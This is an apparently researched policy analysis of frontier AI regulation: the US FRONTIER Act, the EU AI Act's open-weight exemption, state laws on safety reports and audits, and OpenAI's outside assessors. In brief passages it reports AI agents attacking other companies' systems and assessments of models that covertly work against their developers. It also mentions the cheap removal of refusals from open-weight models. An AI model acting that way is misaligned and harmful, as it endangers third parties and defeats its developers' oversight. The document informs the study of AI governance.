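Under the bill, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets others use, modify or copy the model, including by publishing the weights. Access given mainly for evaluation doesn't count, so a developer could let outsiders test a model before it had to publish anything. If a company already offers a model through an API, releasing the weights can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new report. If Meta offered a future Muse model through an API and published its weights later, it would probably have to report twice. The second report would have to include any new catastrophic risk assessment made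 under Meta's framework, and its results.

The bill gives less detail on how to test. It would require large developers to explain how they assess dangerous capabilities and use outside assessors, but it doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and could presumably add a test for it. Companies in the lowest tier must report only the risk assessments they make under a framework, and they don't need to have one. A start-up that trained a large enough model on less than $1 billion could therefore publish its weights without having to report much about catastrophic risk.

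Some open-weight models could also fall below the computing threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the law might not cover dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less computing power. NTIA warned about this kind of measure in 2024, noting that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

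The bill is ambiguous about marginal risk. It excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, unless the other source is also a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same information. But the bill's definition of weapons risk covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", and the developer could argue that a rival's published weights already make the same assistance publicly available.

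If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could order its developer to suspend or restrict it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless renewed. By default, the order would also cover fine-tuned or merged versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. People and hosting sites not working with the developer could apparently keep using weights they had already downloaded. The order would be much more effective before the weights were published, when the developer could still keep them private.

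The bill applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include Moonshot. But fines of up to $1 million a day could be hard to collect from a company in Beijing.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build new models. It would override only less strict state laws, whereas the July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Democrats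 will control both chambers from January, but bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so she would have to introduce it again.

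## The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and its limits

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act excuses some open-source developers from paperwork, but not developers of the most capable models, who must test them for large-scale risks whether or not they publish the weights. Most of the results go to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the public sees little of them.

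### What open-source developers can skip

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the reading of the Act on which the Commission bases its enforcement, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that much computation.

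Under the Act, a model's provider is the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Uploading the weights to a public site counts as putting the model on the market, even if the download is free and the developer is based outside the EU. The site hosting the weights is not the provider.

A provider whose model qualifies as free and open-source, and poses no systemic risk, escapes three duties:

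- keeping technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- writing documentation for companies that build products on the model;
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, because releasing the weights reveals little about either.

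The Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open models contribute to research and economic growth, and that a developer that publishes the weights, the model's design and information on its use has already been transparent. The transparency argument is weak for safety tests, because published weights don't reveal what the developer tested before release. The exemption excuses open developers from keeping a record of those tests, which an auditor would ask for first.

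### Which releases qualify

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission says a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use, limits the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Developers may verify who their users are and forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public, provided they do so proportionately and without discrimination. They may also sell optional support, but they can't offer the model only through their own paid or advertising-funded platform.

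The developer must also publish the weights, the design, and information on the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations. It doesn't have to publish the training code or the training data itself, so a model can qualify for the exemption without being fully open.

Some prominent open-weight models seem to fail the licence condition. rgb.ir's *Mistral Large 3*, an article on a technology website, reports that Meta's licence for Llama 4 has a ceiling of 700 million monthly users. Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, which meets the condition, although the European Open Source AI Index found no training code and no information on the training data. For Large 4, Mistral switched to a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence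 from Mistral. This requirement closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term, so Large 4 would probably have to meet the full documentation duties even if it posed no systemic risk.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Systemic risks are large-scale risks that come from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

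The exemption doesn't cover models classed as posing systemic risk, even if they have an open licence. It rests on the idea that open models are already transparent, but transparency doesn't make a model less able to help with a cyberattack, and the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are released.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the computing threshold. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the notice may be due before training starts, so the AI Office can learn about a powerful open-weight model long before anyone can download it. But the notice mainly covers the amount of computing, and the provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to publish the weights.

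A provider can contest its model's classification as a systemic risk by arguing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The provider can't rely on its safeguards to contest the classification, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a systemic risk, not as proof that none exists. This approach suits open-weight models, since users can remove their safeguards.

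Comparison with the most advanced models is a less suitable test for open-weight models, which trail them by roughly half a year. The Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve. A developer could therefore use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and still argue that the most advanced models are now well ahead of it. If the Commission agreed, the developer would be released from the extra duties because closed models had improved, even though its own model could still cause as much harm as before.

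### A worked estimate for Mistral Large 4

Developers usually estimate training compute with this formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four.

The European Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but sends each token through only a few of its 128 specialised parts. For such a model, P is the number of active parameters, which KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) puts at 49 billion, or 52 billion with the input and output layers. The model would reach the threshold at:

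D = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

With 52 billion active parameters, the figure falls to about 32 trillion training tokens. According to news.at, Mistral's documents don't say how the company classifies the model under the Act, so this calculation is an illustration. But that many tokens is plausible for a leading model, since two of the small models in the Commission's examples were trained on 36 trillion each.

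The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of processors by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. KIberblick reports that Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia processors. If each had a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and averaged half that speed, as in one of the Commission's examples, Mistral would have reached 10²⁵ operations in about 62 days.

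Training after the main run also counts toward the threshold. Stanciuc reports that Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights. On the same assumptions, three weeks on all the processors would add about a third of the threshold. Developers must also count the computing they use to generate private synthetic training data, but not the training of another model from which they distil their own. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% in these estimates, so two honest companies could disagree about whether the same model exceeds the threshold.

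### The extra duties and who sees the results

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four further duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or cause harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
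- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against cyberattacks.

The dangers include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The table compares the paperwork for the two kinds of open model.

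| Record | Qualifying open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Required | Required | The public |
| Documentation for product makers | Not required, but basic usage information must be public | Required | Companies building on the model |
| Training and test documentation, with evaluation results | Not required | Required | The AI Office, on request |
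| Notice of crossing the compute threshold | Not applicable | Required | The Commission |
| Serious incident reports | Not required | Required | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The Act therefore requires developers of the most capable open models to test them, but it doesn't require them to publish the results. The Commission also keeps the information it obtains confidential, to protect trade secrets and public security. A hospital that downloads such a model can read what went into its training but has no right under these rules to see how it performed in a test of cyberattack skills.

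A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model, as well as testing it themselves. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. The second exception may matter for a while, because the European Commission acknowledges that the field of external evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent. The Commission may set out a common approach.

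The Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive details.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor once downloaded, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model. The duty to guard the weights against theft ends once the developer publishes them.

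### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Commission does not want to regulate all of the thousands of people who fine-tune open-weight models, so its guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change is significant. The usual sign of a significant change is that it required more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

If a company modifying a model can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that exceeded that limit would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its version. For other models, its duties would cover only the changes it had made. Whether Cursor became the provider of Composer 2, which it built on a Kimi model, would depend on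 how much training it added.

This rule exempts a law firm that adapts a model to its own documents. Computing power is a poor measure of danger here, because the rule also exempts someone who removes a model's refusals, which may take minutes of computing, and publishes the result.

The original developer has to deal with that danger in advance. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that a provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications on that scale will change the risk. This implies that a provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the cheap removal of refusals. On this reading, a developer that tested only the version it released would not have fully assessed the risk.

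A developer can also clearly exclude the EU from its release. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider, so a European start-up could be responsible for a model it didn't train.

### Who signed the Code

Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report.

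Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories that August. The signatories Arab48 named in October 2026 include neither Meta nor a Chinese company, but they are only part of the list.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. The European Commission expects it to show by other means how it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Meta can therefore reject the Code's methods, but it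 will have to show that its own comply with the law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

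The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the office. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

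By October, the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had replied about safety and security, whereas Mondaq gives that number for the requests about training content. The Commission hasn't named the companies, so outsiders can't tell which open-weight developers it has questioned.

The Commission has also reacted to incidents involving closed models. After OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

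A recall or a suspension order under the FRONTIER Act would achieve much less against an open-weight model than against a closed one. The Commission's powers are strongest before a model is published, when it may know little more than how much computing power the developer plans to use.

### Whether capable models escape scrutiny

The Act's exemption for open models ends at systemic risk, so the criticism that it lets capable models avoid scrutiny is mostly wrong for the largest ones. The criticism is stronger for models just below the compute threshold. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. If its developer had distilled it from a much stronger model, it might be more capable than expected from its training compute. The European Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy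 for capability.

The Commission's power to designate smaller models is meant to cover such cases, but it works poorly for open weights. The extra duties begin only when the provider learns of the designation, and by then people may have been downloading the model for months.

Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, comply with the Act. OpenAI's gpt-oss does not get this extra time because it was released three days after the cutoff.

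Scrutiny also depends on whether the AI Office can check the information providers give it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other campaign groups argue that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing and test results. For an open-weight model, the office could repeat the tests itself but would need the developer's records to verify the computing.

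### Whether the duties are too heavy

Kaplan, by contrast, objects that the demands go too far. This objection can be tested against the EU law principle of proportionality, which limits what a regulator can require. Courts usually consider whether a measure can achieve its purpose, whether a less burdensome one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for what it achieves. Mougán and colleagues apply the same principle in their first proposed step, which is to ask whether a test would provide meaningful information about risk.

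A malicious fine-tuning test of Mistral Large 4 for cyberattacks would pass that first step. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but that figure describes the version it released, whereas the test would examine an altered one. Mistral also concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, as news.at reports.

A lighter test might be enough at first. Mistral could cheaply suppress the model's refusals and measure what it can do. If its capabilities were far below any worrying level, full fine-tuning might add little. If they were close, the extra expense of full fine-tuning would be easy to justify, particularly for a company that raised €3 billion in September.

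The objection is stronger against monitoring after release. A developer can't watch downloaded copies, so requiring it to try would cost money and reveal almost nothing. The developer can still collect public reports of misuse and run new tests when better attack methods appear, which is probably as much as the Commission can reasonably ask.

Organisational duties may also burden small developers more than the tests do. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance, and must give each role enough staff and money. Google can create a department for this, while a start-up may have to assign several roles to people who also train the model.

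The Act sets no minimum revenue for these duties, so a university consortium that crossed the threshold would have the same basic obligations as Google. The Commission promises to give particular consideration to developers releasing their first model with systemic risk. It could help them more by running some of the tests itself, though its evaluation unit would need more staff.

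## State laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety reports and audits

While Congress debates the FRONTIER Act, three states have passed laws for developers of the largest AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three require developers to publish information when they release a model, and Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit. The laws treat open and closed models alike, but their thresholds exclude many developers that publish weights.

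### From SB 1047 to laws on disclosure

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year, to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to be able to shut down every copy they still controlled. Developers of open-weight models opposed it, partly because they feared being held responsible for what others did with modified copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

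A group of experts then wrote a report for the state on how to regulate such models. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report strongly emphasised transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built its findings into SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the law's main tools as published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not require audits or oblige developers to hold back a dangerous model.

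SB 53 doesn't resolve Newsom's objection about smaller models, because it too starts from the amount of computing used in training. In their findings, the legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the law).

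New York's bill also became weaker before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes how pressure from the technology industry conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a later amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

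Andrews attributes the pressure to the industry as a whole, so it's hard to tell how much came from open-weight developers. The developers that signed the July 2026 letter opposed "premature restrictions" on open models. A duty to publish a report is not obviously such a restriction, and open-weight developers have less reason to fear it than they had to fear SB 1047.

### What developers must publish

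All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer is one that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller companies need to give only a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions, so their reports need not include safety results. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

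Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, test models against them and decide on releases. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

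The main differences between the laws appear in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
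| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State body that receives unpublished risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, for large developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

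The unpublished summaries cover the risks of a company's own use of its models, and large developers normally send them every three months. The company keeps the full results behind a public report. It may black out anything necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the original for five years but has no routine duty to show it to the state.

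Even so, the public will learn more from these reports than from the EU's AI Act, under which most test results go to the AI Office. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large company could be fined for announcing that nobody could turn its open-weight model into a serious weapon if its own tests suggested otherwise.

None of the laws specifies which tests to run. A developer can leave tests of maliciously fine-tuned versions out of its framework, follow the framework exactly and report honest results for the model as shipped. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A million-dollar fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large", and far below the EU's maximum.

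### How the laws apply to open weights

The laws neither exempt open-weight models nor set special duties for them. As in the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it. The closest California comes to mentioning open-weight models separately is requiring its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider advice from the open-source community, among others.

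This equal treatment has odd results. Suppose a large developer offers a model through an API in March and publishes the same weights in June. It must publish a report in March. Whether it must publish another in June depends on whether the release counts as a substantial modification, and the laws let each large developer explain in its framework how it decides that. The weights haven't changed, so a company could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need a new report, even though it can no longer withdraw the model once the weights are public. The federal FRONTIER Act deals with this case explicitly.

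The definition of a critical safety incident also suits closed models better. The developer of a closed model must report a death that results from theft of the model's weights, or a death or injury caused by an unauthorised modification. But anyone may modify a model released under a permissive licence, so its developer would apparently have to report a death caused by a fine-tuned copy only if it was part of a catastrophe on the scale the laws describe.

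People who alter someone else's model are mostly outside the laws too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act doesn't cover companies that only use, host, license or build applications on others' models, which exempts Hugging Face and ordinary start-ups. California and New York also define a frontier developer by the computing power it has itself used or intends to use, so someone who uses little computing to remove a model's refusals and then publishes the result would probably not qualify.

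### Five developers and the thresholds

The table applies the two thresholds to five developers of open-weight models. Compute judgements are estimates where the developer hasn't published a figure.

| Developer | More than 10²⁶ operations? | Revenue above $500 million? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Unknown for Muse Spark | Yes | Full duties for any model above the compute threshold |
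| Nvidia | Unknown for its latest Nemotron models | Yes | Full duties for any model above the compute threshold |
| Mistral | Almost certainly not for Large 4 | Unknown | Outside |
| Moonshot AI | Unknown for Kimi K3, but probably not | Unknown | Probably outside |
| Ai2 | No for Olmo 3 | Very unlikely for a non-profit institute | Outside |

By the formula used for the EU threshold, Mistral would have had to train Large 4 on about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot would have needed about 120 trillion tokens for Kimi K3, over three times as many as for the small models in the European Commission's examples, if Kimi K3 used the same share of its parameters for each token as Large 4. Moonshot may therefore have used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train Kimi K3, which completed a simulated attack on a corporate network.

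The duty to report depends on the model as well as the company. OpenAI probably trained gpt-oss with far less than 10²⁶ operations, so a similar release today would probably require no report under any of these laws, regardless of OpenAI's revenue.

The revenue threshold creates a second gap, which particularly benefits open-weight developers because they give their models away. For example, a start-up might have raised $2 billion, earned $40 million last year and trained a model with twice the threshold amount of computing. It could publish the weights with a short report on languages and intended uses. It would have to report critical incidents, but the fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. New York's earlier definition of a large developer was based on computing, so it might have covered this company, but the amendment replaced it with California's revenue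 test.

Foreign developers are not exempt. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, which would include a copy downloaded to a server in Manhattan. But a state would have at least as much trouble as the federal government collecting a fine from a company in Beijing.

### Illinois's audits and California's auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor once a year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that California and New York have no equivalent audit requirement.

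The company must give the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It may require auditors to read documents on its premises without taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material departures, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

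This is an audit of compliance, so its value depends on what the company promised. If Meta's framework called for a malicious fine-tuning test before any release of weights, the auditor could check the training logs to see whether Meta ran it. If the framework didn't mention such a test, the auditor could suggest improvements to Meta's compliance procedures but would have no breach to report. Because the developer picks the auditor, a lenient firm could attract more business.

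Newsom signed two California bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating auditors, which the bill calls "independent verification organizations". The criteria must include technical expertise, independence and sound methods. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing auditors. The organisations will report each year on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish their findings about any model.

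SB 813 expressly avoids making an audit a condition of releasing a model, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The main incentive for developers is that a court can consider a properly conducted audit if someone sues over harm from a model, although the audit isn't conclusive. An earlier version of the bill went further by having a state commission write both minimum and advanced standards for assessing models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

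The other bill, AB 1405, became law the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors and requires anyone who offers or conducts AI audits to register, according to the legal alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed industry associations, including TechCA, among the bill's opponents. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, saying the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. It warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage uneven or doubtful audits and make people distrust them. That was a fair criticism of a registry alone, but SB 813 should help if the agency writes good criteria, which may take until 2028.

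Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws lay the groundwork for future audit requirements. If she is right, the criteria written under a voluntary scheme could determine what a compulsory audit examines.

### What an audit adds to public testing

Open-weight developers may still need auditors, even though anyone can test their published weights. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's tests or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some details should stay confidential, and some need an expert to interpret them. The paper's proposed audits would therefore check a company's claims using deep access to non-public information. They would cover the company's security, internal use of models and decision-making as well as the models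 themselves.

They define frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The leading open-weight models meet this definition, including those below the states' compute threshold.

Because audits differ in how much they can establish, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
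- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

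The gpt-oss release shows why the level matters. Testing the downloaded weights could not confirm OpenAI's statement to METR that it had set its biology thresholds in advance. An auditor at AAL-2 could ask to see the dated record of the decision and interview the people who made it, but only an auditor at AAL-4 could rule out that the record was forged.

Open weights make part of the auditor's job easier. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days as the company adjusts the system, and they want findings to lapse when their assumptions fail. A fixed set of weights doesn't change in this way, but a finding that its safeguards are hard to remove can still become outdated overnight if someone publishes a better attack.

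Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably gain work if audits became normal. But the paper also warns that audits could turn into box-ticking, and it asks for alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. It proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one for American accountants, but Illinois did not create one.

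### What OpenAI's assessors can see

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of each:

- Apollo will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will see training data, flagged behaviour and records of how OpenAI intervened.
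- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after the main training.
- Goodfire will study models while they are still in training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Almost none of this material comes with published weights. A researcher who downloads a model can make it misbehave, but can't learn whether staff saw the same behaviour months earlier, what they did about it, or whether the monitoring system raised an alarm. Those facts matter a good deal in judging how far to trust the company's next release, open or closed.

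Critics think the assessors will see too little. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

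OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and they may publish their findings once OpenAI has removed confidential details.

The restriction on conversations is probably the most serious. A worried engineer can tell an assessor about a problem that the assessor would not have known to look for in documents. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak may have a grievance over his firing, but the published terms support his main point.

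The outside researchers who investigated that attack also had only six days on site, and Mother Jones reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. Apollo's four months should allow a much closer look. Still, the access is far better than any that Moonshot or Z.ai is known to have granted. Unlike OpenAI's assessors, an Illinois auditor would have a legal right to the material it needs.

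### Whether audits favour large companies

Opponents of required audits argue that the requirement entrenches large firms. An audit is expensive for a company of any size, and Google can spread the cost over far more revenue than a start-up can. Qualified auditors are also scarce, so the biggest customers might book most of them. If publishing a model required a yearly audit, some small teams would stop publishing, leaving the market to companies that sell access to closed models.

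Illinois requires audits only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take at most 0.4% of such a company's revenue. New York and Illinois also charge only large developers for the cost of running their schemes. These limits convincingly answer concerns about the direct burden.

It is less convincing about customers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence. A hospital choosing between two similar models would then have good reason to pick the audited one, and a small open-weight developer could lose the contract even if no law applied to it. Less demanding audits for less capable models would help, as would accepting tests that independent researchers have already run on the published weights.

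The revenue threshold that protects small developers also lets a start-up with $40 million in revenue release a frontier model without an audit. A state could prevent this by basing the audit requirement on what a model can do and paying for the audits of companies that can't afford them, but none of the three states has done so.
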